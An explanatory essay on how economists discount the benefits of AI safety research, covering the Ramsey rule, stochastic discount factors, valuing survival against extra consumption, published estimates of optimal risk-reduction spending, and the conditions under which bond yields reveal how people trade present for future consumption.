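# Discounting the benefits of AI safety research when markets are incomplete and investors disagree about timelines

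## What does it mean to discount a benefit that arrives after transformative AI?

Discounting means working out what a future benefit is worth today. Economists discount when they judge a dam or a climate policy, because people pay for it now and the benefits arrive decades later, perhaps for other people. Spending on AI safety research also comes before its benefits, but the world in which they arrive may be far richer than ours, or may contain no people at all.

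AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they do not. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe as the challenge of ensuring that AI smarter than humans pursues goals matching human values. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving four academic alignment projects up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A whole institute costs more. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Philanthropic funding totals roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, based on adding up the figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running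 list of donors. Many of those figures are best guesses with some double counting, and they exclude spending by AI companies and governments. More money will probably follow. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Some AI safety research helps immediately by making today's systems more reliable. But a large share is for systems that do not exist yet, especially transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the human situation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date it arrives.

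### More consumption, or a lower chance of extinction

Safety research can bring two kinds of benefit. It can raise consumption in a good outcome, for instance by letting people trust AI systems with more of the economy's work. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, so an extra dollar would go to people who are already very rich. Research can also bring a survival benefit, a lower probability of human extinction, which is not a quantity of goods.

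Economists can still put a price on reducing AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even with no weight on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

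So the argument for some safety spending does not depend on caring about the year 3000, but discounting does affect how much to spend and how soon the research should pay off. Future wealth also matters, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone a hundred times richer, while there is no obvious reason why staying alive would be worth less to them.

### Present value and the rates behind it

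The present value of a benefit is the sum of money today that is worth the same. In the simplest case, which Gollier (2024) gives in *Discounting*, a newcomer's guide, the discount rate is 5%, so a sure 100 next year is worth 100/1.05 = 95.24 today, and a sure 100 in a century is worth 0.76.

The discount factor applies the same idea to a single unit of benefit, giving 0.95 for next year and 0.0076 for a century ahead. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines it as the largest amount of consumption worth giving up now for one more unit at the later date. If the discount rate is a constant r, the discount factor after t years is e^(−rt).

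The real interest rate is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation. If someone lends $100 and gets back $105 a year later, and prices rose 3% over that year, they earned a real rate of just under 2%. Yields on TIPS, US Treasury bonds indexed to inflation, measure this rate directly, so nobody has to guess future inflation.

A person's marginal rate of substitution is how much consumption today they would give up for a little more at a later date or in a particular future state. Gollier explains it with poor John and rich Croesus, who consumes twice as much. Suppose that people who do not know which of the two they will be would accept taking a dollar from John only if Croesus gains at least four. If John stands for people today and Croesus for people in 35 years, after steady 2% annual growth has doubled consumption, the marginal rate of substitution is one quarter. People would give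 up 25 cents today for a dollar in 35 years, which is equivalent to an annual discount rate of 4%.

A person who can borrow and lend freely will do so until their marginal rate of substitution between present and future consumption matches the interest rate. We can therefore infer from bond yields how people value future consumption relative to present consumption, but only under conditions that are easily violated.

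### The Ramsey rule

The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 what the discount rate should depend on. In its usual modern form, the Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + γg.

Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Risk aversion, γ, is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. In this simple model, it also determines how strongly people want to even out consumption over time.

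Suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. If consumption grows at rate g for t years, an extra unit at the end is worth e^(−γgt) times what it is worth now. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−ρt). The discount factor is therefore e^(−(ρ+γg)t), and the discount rate is ρ + γg.

With γ = 2, growth of 2% and no pure time preference, the rule gives Gollier's 4%. Chow and colleagues set γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, so growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and the 30% growth in their good transformative case implies 31%. A dollar of consumption ten years away is worth about 82 cents today at a rate of 2%, but less than five cents at 31%. A yearly risk of extinction also raises the rate by increasing ρ, since later consumption has no value if nobody is alive to enjoy it.

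The term γg applies only to extra consumption, so it does not justify valuing a life saved in a rich future less than a life saved now.

### When nobody knows how rich the future will be

The Ramsey rule in this form takes growth as known. With AI it is anything but, and the remedy is to apply the rule separately to each possible future. The result is the stochastic discount factor, written M: a discount factor that takes one value in each future state, high where people are poor and low where they are rich. In the simple model, M = e^(−ρt) × (future consumption / present consumption)^(−γ). The value of any payoff is then

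value today = E[M × payoff],

where E stands for the average over future states, weighted by their probabilities. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, build their study of bond yields on this equation. A safe bond that pays one unit in every state has the price E[M], so bond prices carry information about the average of M and nothing else about it.

The average is often not enough. By the ordinary rule for the mean of a product,

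E[M × payoff] = E[M] × E[payoff] + cov(M, payoff).

The covariance is positive when the payoff tends to be large in states where people are poor, and negative when it tends to be large in states where they are rich. An example from Gollier shows how large the covariance can get. Over a century, consumption has a 90% chance of growing by 2.33% a year and a 10% chance of shrinking by 1% a year, with γ = 2 and ρ = 0. M is about 0.009 in the growing economy and 7.4 in the shrinking one. Three projects each have an expected payoff of 1,000 in a hundred years.

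| Project | Payoff if the economy grows | Payoff if it shrinks | E[M] × E[payoff] | Covariance term | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 747 | 0 | 747 |
| Pays mostly in bad times | 500 | 5,500 | 747 | +3,321 | 4,068 |
| Pays mostly in good times | 1,100 | 100 | 747 | −664 | 83 |

The safe project's value corresponds to a discount rate of only 0.29% a year, although consumption grows by 2% on average, because the small chance of a shrinking economy dominates the average of M. Applying that rate to all three projects would value each at 747, which is less than a fifth of the right value for the project that pays in bad times and nine times the right value for the one that pays in good times. The safe rate alone is enough only when a project's payoff is unrelated to people's future wealth.

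Safety research is rarely of that sort. Work that makes an AI boom more productive delivers its benefits when people are rich, like the project worth 83. Work that softens a bad outcome, in which people survive but are poor, is closer to insurance, like the intensive care units and earthquake-resistant buildings that Gollier uses as examples. After extinction, M is zero, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, because people do not value payouts they will not be alive to receive. Research that makes extinction less likely changes the probabilities in the formula rather than the payoff in a given state, so the covariance term cannot determine its value.

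M can also differ from person to person, and safety funders are an unusual case. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of major donors' wealth depends on AI, and asks what would happen to safety budgets if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One reply was that funding would be worth much less in that world anyway. If that is right, these donors have the most money in the futures where safety work is most urgent, unlike an average household buying Treasury bonds.

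### Rates from markets and rates from ethics

The OECD distinguishes two approaches to choosing a discount rate. The positive, or descriptive, approach starts from the rates of return and trade-offs seen in the economy. The normative, or prescriptive, approach starts from social welfare and is used to work out what price future benefits ought to have.

One argument for discounting at market rates is opportunity cost. Gollier notes that if a safe investment turns one dollar into four over 35 years, it makes no sense to put the dollar into a safe project that returns three. The US government relied on this reasoning in 2023 when it replaced an official rate of 7% for judging public policies with one of 2%. Greaves adds that when society saves too little, a project that fails this test can still be better than consuming the money now, even though it is worse than some other investment. The argument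 has force for a foundation that could leave its endowment invested, because the other investment is a real option.

Greaves also sets out an argument from democracy, which is that the interest rate reflects how the public actually trades present for future consumption, and a democratic government should respect that. This argument applies less strongly to a private foundation, because it has no mandate from voters.

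The best-known clash between the two approaches came over the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, arguing that only the possibility of extinction justifies discounting later people's wellbeing. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that the Review's rates did not fit observed returns and saving. Nordhaus's model, which set pure time preference at 3% to fit them, gave a best carbon price for 2005 of about $17 a ton. With Stern's 0.1%, the price rose to $159. When Nordhaus kept the 0.1% but raised γ to 2.25 so that the model again matched market data, the price fell below $20. On this view, a funder can choose ρ on ethical grounds, provided that ρ and γ together reproduce observed returns.

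The ethical tradition runs from Ramsey through the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote on discounting in 1992, to Stern. Its main premise is impartiality, which implies that curing a headache is worth the same in any year. Greaves also reports an argument from Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else is affected. The later life is surely the better outcome, but it can be ranked worse if pure time preference is positive.

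Critics reply that impartiality asks too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require people today to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Cowen and Parfit answer that one can value future wellbeing equally without having to maximise the total. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, finds broad agreement among moral philosophers that pure time preference should be zero, but argues that partiality towards one's own generation can justify a positive rate. Ethical reasoning can also favour a rate closer to the market's. According to *The cross-sectional implications of the social discount rate*, a planner who adds up everyone's utility in each period cannot use a rate far below the market's without extreme bias between age groups.

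The ethical discount rate can be higher than the market rate. Gollier rejects pure time preference and still gets a rate of about 4% for a steadily growing economy, while safe real interest rates averaged around 1% over the past century.

Stern made a small allowance for extinction but treated the risk as exogenous, meaning that the climate policy under study does not affect it. Safety research is different because its funder is paying to change that risk. Such a funder would still find it convenient to discount at a bond yield, which raises the question of whether doing so is justified.

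## How much does the discount rate change the value of safety research?

The effect of the discount rate depends on what kind of benefit the research produces. If the benefit is a fixed sum when transformative AI arrives, and arrival is likely within a decade or so, moving from a low rate to a high one reduces its value by about a quarter. If the benefit is extra consumption after an AI boom, using the wrong rate can overstate its value seventeenfold. If the benefit is a better chance of survival, its value barely falls, provided that the value of life rises with income.

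### The wait before arrival

Suppose a project yields a fixed sum B on the day transformative AI arrives. Let arrival have a constant yearly hazard λ, meaning that in any short period dt the chance of arrival is λdt if it has not happened yet. The mean wait is then 1/λ years. The probability density of arrival at time t is λe^(−λt), and a payment at time t is worth Be^(−rt) today. Adding up over all possible dates gives

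value today = ∫ λe^(−λt) × Be^(−rt) dt = Bλ/(λ + r).

Discounting at rate r has the same effect as a yearly risk r of permanently losing the payment. The fraction λ/(λ + r) is the probability that transformative AI arrives before that loss. The table compares a rate of 2.7% with the 7% that the US government used until 2023.

| Mean wait | λ | Value at r = 2.7% | Value at r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
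| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.79B | 0.59B |
| 50 years | 0.02 | 0.43B | 0.22B |

The higher rate cuts the project's value by a quarter if the mean wait is ten years, and by almost half if it is fifty. The rate before arrival matters less when timelines are short because it applies for less time.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists expected arrival dates from several sources, ranging from 2027 to 2047. If these are mean dates, the mean wait from 2026 ranges from one year to 21. The project is worth 4% more at a 2.7% discount rate than at 7% if the mean wait is one year, and 58% more if it is 21 years.

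Discounting from the mean date alone understates the value. A sure payment in fifty years is worth 0.03B at 7%, about a seventh of the 0.22B in the table. The table's figure is higher because a constant hazard leaves some chance of arrival in the next few years, and those early payments make up most of the value.

The formula also assumes that the research is ready whenever transformative AI comes. If the project needs three years of work and is useless when AI arrives sooner, its value is multiplied by e^(−3(λ+r)). With r at 2.7%, the value falls from 0.79B to 0.54B for a ten-year mean wait, and from 0.43B to 0.37B for a fifty-year one. For people with short timelines, the value of the research depends less on the interest rate and more on whether the work is finished in time.

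### Extra consumption after arrival

Many benefits would come after AI has changed the economy. If a boom starts today and consumption grows by 30% a year for ten years, it reaches about twenty times its starting level. The Ramsey rule gave a discount rate of 31% for such growth (with ρ = 1% and γ = 1), so a unit of consumption at the end of the boom is worth about 0.045 today. With γ = 2, it is worth 0.002.

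If the boom starts only when transformative AI arrives, after a mean wait of ten years, the value falls further, to 0.035 at a rate of 2.7% during the wait or 0.026 at 7%. The boom reduces the value far more than the wait does. Using 2.7% through the boom as well would put the unit's value, measured from the day of arrival, at 0.76, seventeen times too high. On these assumptions, research that only makes very rich people slightly richer is a poor investment, whichever rate applies before arrival.

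### Why survival benefits behave differently

Let u(c) be the wellbeing from a year of life with consumption c, on a scale where being dead counts as zero, and let u'(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The consumption value of a life-year is then u(c)/u'(c). For small changes in the risk of death, people would trade consumption for life at this rate.

A life-year at a later date T is worth u(c_T)/u'(c_T) units of consumption at that date. To convert those units into consumption today, we multiply by the discount factor for consumption, e^(−ρT)u'(c_T)/u'(c_0):

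[u(c_T)/u'(c_T)] × [e^(−ρT)u'(c_T)/u'(c_0)] = e^(−ρT)u(c_T)/u'(c_0).

The marginal utility of later consumption, u'(c_T), cancels. Growth makes each later dollar less valuable, but it makes people willing to pay more dollars for their lives in the same proportion. This leaves pure time preference and any change in how good a year of life is.

If wellbeing per year is u = 5 + ln c and consumption starts at 1, a life-year now is worth 5 units of consumption, or five years' consumption at the starting level. After the ten-year boom, ln c has reached 3, so a life-year brings 8 units of wellbeing and people would pay about 161 units of consumption for it. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.045 gives a present value of 7.2 units, about 1.45 times the value of a life-year now.

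An analyst who kept the value of a life-year fixed at 5 and discounted it at 31% would get 0.23, about a thirtieth of the correct figure. Discounting the same fixed value at 2.7% would give 3.8, roughly half the correct figure. Discounting at a market rate therefore undervalues survival unless the analyst also lets the value of life rise with income.

The British government already makes this correction for health. Its standard discount rate, set out in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, is 3.5%, of which 1.5% is for time preference (including an allowance for catastrophes) and 2% is for rising wealth. It discounts health benefits at 1.5%, leaving out the wealth part. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, instead recommend giving health a money value that grows by about 2% a year and discounting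 it like everything else. They note that this would make no material difference to the results, as the cancellation above implies. Omitting the correction in an ordinary economy makes the discount rate about two percentage points too high. In the boom described here, the correction would require the value of a life-year to grow by about 35% a year.

The same reasoning applies to the wait before transformative AI arrives. If a year of life stays about equally good during that wait, ρ replaces r in the hazard formula. With ρ = 1%, a survival benefit at arrival keeps 91% of its value if the mean wait is ten years and 67% if it is fifty.

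### The value of being alive

The constant 5 in u sets how much people value being alive relative to consuming more. It is close to official practice. Jones values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times yearly consumption per person. Spread over the roughly 40 years that a 40-year-old American has left, that makes a life-year worth about 4.5 years of consumption. A life-year after the boom would be worth 2.3 times one now if the constant were 2, and 1.2 times if it were 10. The ratio stays above 0.9 for any positive constant.

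Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, which some readers will find implausible for human wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The function u = 6 − 1/c, for which γ = 2, also makes a life-year now worth 5. After the boom it gives 5.95, so a life-year then is worth 1.08 times one now. A ceiling removes most of the gain from growth but leaves the survival benefit almost intact.

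The ceiling matters more for deciding whether to build dangerous AI at all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises a 2024 model by Jones in which explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if utility is close to logarithmic or AI greatly increases life expectancy. The second case follows from the cancellation above, because longer lives, like avoided extinction, add life-years, which do not lose their value as people grow rich.

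The rate of pure time preference, ρ, matters much more if future people count. Suppose every life-year is equally good. For someone with forty years left, the discounted total is 38 life-years at ρ = 0.2% and 17 at ρ = 5%, so the choice of ρ changes the value of survival by a factor of about two. For a population of constant size that continues indefinitely, the total is 1/ρ years, which is 500 at the lower rate and 20 at the higher, a factor of 25. If ρ is zero, the total is infinite.

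### Estimates that count people alive today

Jones's model has one decision: what share x of income to spend on safety each year for the next ten years, at the end of which humanity faces a single risk of extinction. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending (1% in the baseline), φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove (one half in the baseline), and α is how effective spending is. Jones chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Spending is optimal when the wellbeing people lose from giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the wellbeing they gain from the lower risk. In the baseline, the optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

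Jones discounts at 1% a year, so a life saved ten years from now counts for about 90% of a life saved today. The discounting covers only those ten years. To value the years after that, Jones reduces the $10 million figure by a quarter, because ten of the forty remaining years will have passed. Jones does not raise the value of life to reflect an AI boom, which keeps the estimate low.

Putting 2.7% into Jones's equation instead of 1% lowers the best spending to about 14% of GDP, and 7% lowers it to about 9.6%. The rate would have to reach about 17% a year before it became best to spend nothing. Several other inputs matter more:

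| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 1% | 9.6% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the wait, keeping the yearly discount rate at 1%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the estimate. Jones had no measurements to narrow the range, so the draws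 run from spending having no effect to a year's GDP removing 99% of the removable risk.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's ordinary rules for cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion in total. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion before discounting.

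They then assume the least favourable timing, with all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end of the decade, and a discount rate of 7%. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only benefits to them are counted. On these figures, it would break even at a discount rate of about 12%.

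Under assumptions they consider more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The larger risk reduction raises the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of five, while the lower discount rate raises it by a factor of less than 1.5. Both calculations hold the value of a life constant for ten years, so they underestimate the benefits if incomes rise.

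The result depends on the assumed reduction in risk, which has little support. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost. The calculation is good evidence that the case for preventing catastrophes holds up under discounting, but it does not establish that AI safety research would pass the test by itself.

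They deliberately leave out later generations. They argue that a policy that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it.

### Estimates that count the whole future

Growiec and Prettner count later generations by imagining a planner who adds up discounted wellbeing over an infinite future. The planner compares two worlds. In one, AI never takes over the main economic decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and growth is much faster, but humanity may die out, immediately or later. They repeat the calculation for values of ρ from 0.2% to 5%. Counting a growing population would have the same effect as lowering ρ.

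The table shows their results for growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover. The first three rows show the most danger the planner would accept in exchange for this growth. The last three assume that AI is coming anyway and that γ = 1, and show the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger.

| Result | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
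| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, γ = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, γ = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, γ = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Price of avoiding certain extinction in 100 years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% | 27% |
| Price of avoiding a 10% risk of immediate extinction | nearly 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
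| Price of avoiding a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk after 50 years | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |

The discount rate matters most when extinction comes late. A planner with ρ = 5% would give up 27% of consumption to prevent certain extinction in a century, while one with ρ = 1% would give up almost everything. To prevent an immediate 10% risk, the planner would give up more than 80% at every rate. The last row uses risks in line with a low estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the share given up still varies about fivefold across rates. A separate result hardly depends on ρ. If the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 rejects AI at every rate tested, unless that link is extremely weak.

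Whether a more patient planner accepts more or less risk depends on γ. With γ = 1, a patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk, because the benefits of faster growth keep accumulating and the planner gives more weight to distant years. With γ = 1.5, the most patient planner accepts the least risk, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on wellbeing anyway, so AI adds little for someone willing to wait.

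The very small acceptable risks for γ = 1.5 result more from the scale of u than from the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Wellbeing is therefore already at 99.5% of its ceiling, and even growth of 30% a year can hardly improve it. This scale also makes a life-year worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 4.5 in Jones's figures. If a life-year is instead worth five years of consumption, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an acceptable immediate risk of about 18% at ρ = 3%, rather than 0.28%.

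The prices for γ = 1 are much less sensitive to this choice. With a life-year worth five years of consumption, the price of avoiding a 10% immediate risk at ρ = 3% falls only from 87% of consumption to 78%. But these are prices for eliminating the risk, and the model has no equivalent of Jones's α to measure how much safety a dollar buys. They are therefore upper limits on what a working solution would be worth, not recommended research budgets.

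## When does a market interest rate equal the rate at which people trade present for future?

A market interest rate equals the rate at which a person trades present for future when that person can buy and sell a safe bond freely, keeps all the interest, and wants the bond only for its repayment. Many people do not meet these conditions. Even for those who do, the rate applies only to payoffs that are the same in every future state, and few benefits of safety research are like that.

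### One saver's choice

Suppose a bond costs q today and pays one unit of consumption, for certain, t years from now. A saver who buys a small extra amount ξ gives up qξ of consumption today, which costs qξ × u'(c₀) in wellbeing. Later they gain ξ units, which are worth ξ × e^(−ρt) × E[u'(c_t)] on average. While the gain exceeds the cost, they should buy more, and while it falls short, they should sell. They stop when the two are equal:

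q × u'(c₀) = e^(−ρt) × E[u'(c_t)].

Dividing by u'(c₀) gives

q = E[e^(−ρt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c₀)] = E[M].

The price of the bond equals the saver's own expected marginal rate of substitution, a condition called the Euler equation. Cochrane derives most of asset pricing from it in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a widely used finance textbook.

Trading produces this equality. Take a saver with log utility and no time preference who consumes 1 now and expects to consume 1.05 next year. They value a bond that pays 1 next year at 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If the bond costs only 0.90, they buy about 0.03 units. Their consumption falls to 0.97 now and rises to 1.08 next year, and the bond is then worth 0.90 to them.

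Cochrane (2004) points out in *Applying the Basic Model* that the equation applies to each investor separately, whatever other investors do and whatever wages or other untraded income that investor has. It requires neither complete markets nor a typical investor who represents everyone. By the same reasoning, a person would pay up to E[M × payoff], using their own M, for a small amount of a payoff that nobody trades.

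### What the equation requires of the saver

The saver must first be able to trade the bond. Otherwise, they cannot trade until their marginal rate of substitution matches the market price. A person with no safe way to save for old age might be willing to pay 1.10 today for a unit of consumption in retirement, while other people buy the same unit for 0.95.

They must also not be at a borrowing limit. Borrowing is equivalent to selling a bond, since the borrower receives the price q now and repays one unit later. Someone with log utility and no time preference who is sure their consumption will double values a later unit at 0.5 units now. If bonds sell at 0.95, they would like to borrow heavily, but lenders may not accept expected wealth as security. If they can't borrow, they still value a later unit at 0.5, which is a discount rate of 100% over the period, while the market rate is about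 5%.

Most people can borrow some money, but at a higher rate than they earn on savings. Someone who could earn 2% or borrow at 12% may do neither, and their own discount rate can then lie anywhere between those rates. Cochrane notes that such gaps, like limits on selling, turn the equation into a set of inequalities. If nobody can borrow, the person who most wants to save determines the bond's price. Chow and colleagues call this person the marginal saver. They describe a model by the economist Iván Werning in which risks to the marginal saver's income push the interest rate down for everyone.

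Taxes make the rate a saver keeps lower than the rate the market pays. The United States taxes both the interest on TIPS and the adjustment for inflation. With a real yield of 2%, inflation of 3% and a tax rate of 30%, the saver pays about 1.5 percentage points in tax and keeps a real return of 0.5%. Over thirty years, the saver's discount factor is 0.86, compared with 0.55 at the untaxed rate. A charity that pays no tax on its interest keeps the full 2%, so the same bond implies different rates for the charity and for the people it serves.

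The bond must also be free of default risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that the borrower repays nothing, the yield has to be about one percentage point higher to attract the same saver. It has to be higher still if default is most likely when savers are poor. Chow and colleagues found that they had to allow for default when comparing real interest rates across countries. Ordinary Treasury bonds have a related problem, because inflation can reduce what their fixed repayments buy.

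Some people hold bonds for reasons other than the repayment. A bank will pay extra for Treasury bonds because it can use them as collateral or sell them within minutes. If this convenience is worth κ today, the equation becomes q = E[M] + κ, and the yield is lower than the holder's own discount rate. The yield on TIPS may instead be higher than that rate, because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds and buyers want a somewhat higher yield in return. But TIPS also guarantee that deflation will not reduce the final repayment below its original amount, so buyers accept a lower yield. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be fairly small.

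They also list the term premium, the extra yield that investors want on long bonds because future interest rates are uncertain. The term premium makes it harder to forecast short-term rates from a long yield. But the Euler equation still holds for a saver who keeps a thirty-year bond to maturity, because the price still equals that saver's expected M over thirty years.

The saver must also plan ahead. Someone who never considers how AI might change their income will not adjust their saving to it, and if nobody considered it, AI prospects would not affect interest rates. If households ignore AI but professional investors do not, AI prospects can still affect bond yields, as in another model that Chow and colleagues describe. The yield then reflects the investors' expectations and is a poor guide to how well off the households will be.

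The project must also be small. The Euler equation gives the value of the first extra unit of consumption. A project that adds a lot to someone's consumption makes each further unit less valuable, so multiplying the first unit's value by the size of the project overstates the total. Cochrane warns that analysts often forget this when they value investments that people must take whole or not at all. A project large enough to change the economy's prospects would also change the interest rate.

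### How many people meet these conditions

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, while only about 1% owned bonds directly. Many more own bonds through funds or keep money in a bank, but often at a lower rate than the Treasury pays. Borrowing limits are also common. Kaplan, Violante and Weidner, in *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (2014), estimated that about a third of American households have almost no savings they can easily spend, although many own a house or have a pension. These households are the least likely to satisfy the equation.

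Direct tests have gone badly for the Euler equation. Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton's classic 1982 test found little support for it, according to Noahpinion's blog post *the equation at core of modern macro* (2014). In *Euler equations and money market interest rates* (2007), Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba used US data and several descriptions of household preferences to calculate the interest rates that the equation implies. These rates generally moved in the opposite direction to the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank targets. When the central bank raises its rate, consumption growth slows for a few quarters, but the equation associates slower growth with a lower rate.

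Gareis and Mayer (2013), in *Euler equations and money market interest rates*, replied with simulations in which shocks to the risk premium produce the same negative correlation. The risk premium in such models is a gap between the central bank's rate and the return that savers require. If that explanation is right, savers may still balance present against future consumption, but they don't use the central bank's rate to do so.

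Stock returns are a harder test because they depend on how M varies between states as well as on its average. Cochrane fitted the standard model to ten groups of New York Stock Exchange shares sorted by company size. The best fit required γ = 241, whereas Gollier uses 2 and Chow and colleagues use 1. Even with γ = 241, the errors were about as large as the differences in returns that the model had to explain.

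These tests use national consumption, so they test the Euler equation together with the assumption that a typical person's consumption follows the national total. The equation may hold for the people who trade bonds but fail for the nation as a whole. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research suggesting that different groups of people set the prices of safe and risky assets. A wealthy foundation with an endowment probably meets the conditions better than the average household does. For such a foundation, the bond yield is a sound guide to whether to spend a safe dollar this year or later.

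### What complete markets add

The Euler equation for a safe bond involves only the average of M, whereas complete markets determine M in every state. Suppose people can buy a claim that pays one unit only if state s occurs. A person who thinks the state has probability π_s will trade the claim until π_s × M_s equals its price. Everyone faces the same price, so everyone ends up with the same π_s × M_s.

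If people also agree on the probabilities, they have the same M in every state, and this single stochastic discount factor gives the price of any payoff, whoever receives it. If they disagree on the probabilities, their M's differ by exactly enough to offset the disagreement, so they still agree on what a unit is worth in each state. Once an analyst picks a set of probabilities, a single stochastic discount factor used with those probabilities still gives the price of any payoff.

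When people share the same beliefs, have log utility and are equally patient, complete markets make everyone's consumption rise or fall by the same percentage. Rich people stay richer than poor people, but nobody suffers a setback alone, because everyone has insured against it. Real people's consumption does not move together like this. Duffie adds in *Asset Pricing in Incomplete Markets* that the standard theory, which assumes complete markets, seems unable to explain how much asset prices fluctuate or why risky assets earn so much more than safe ones.

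When markets are incomplete, people who trade freely still place the same value on spanned payoffs, which are those that a portfolio of traded assets can reproduce, but they may value other payoffs differently.

### A worker and an owner

Suppose a worker and an owner of AI companies both have log utility and no time preference, and both consume 1 today. There are two equally likely future states, one in which workers share in AI's gains and one in which AI displaces them. The only asset they can trade is a safe bond. M is then consumption today divided by later consumption.

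| | Worker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption today | 1 | 1 |
| Later consumption if workers share the gains | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Later consumption if AI displaces workers | 0.75 | 2 |
| M if workers share the gains | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| M if AI displaces workers | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Value of the bond | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of a project that pays 1 only under displacement | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Each person values the bond at the average of their own two M's, which is 1.00. At that price neither wants to trade, the real interest rate is zero, and the Euler equation holds for both. But a small project that pays off only under displacement is worth 0.5 × 1.33 = 0.67 per unit of payoff to the worker and 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 to the owner. An analyst who discounts the expected payoff of 0.5 at the bond rate gets 0.50, which is neither person's value.

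The bond price is also a misleading guide to growth. The pair's total consumption will rise by 23% on average, from 2 to either 2.17 or 2.75. Yet the interest rate is zero, which under the Ramsey rule, with log utility and no time preference, would imply that nobody expects growth. The rate is zero because each of them fears a state that the other would welcome, and the bond is their only protection.

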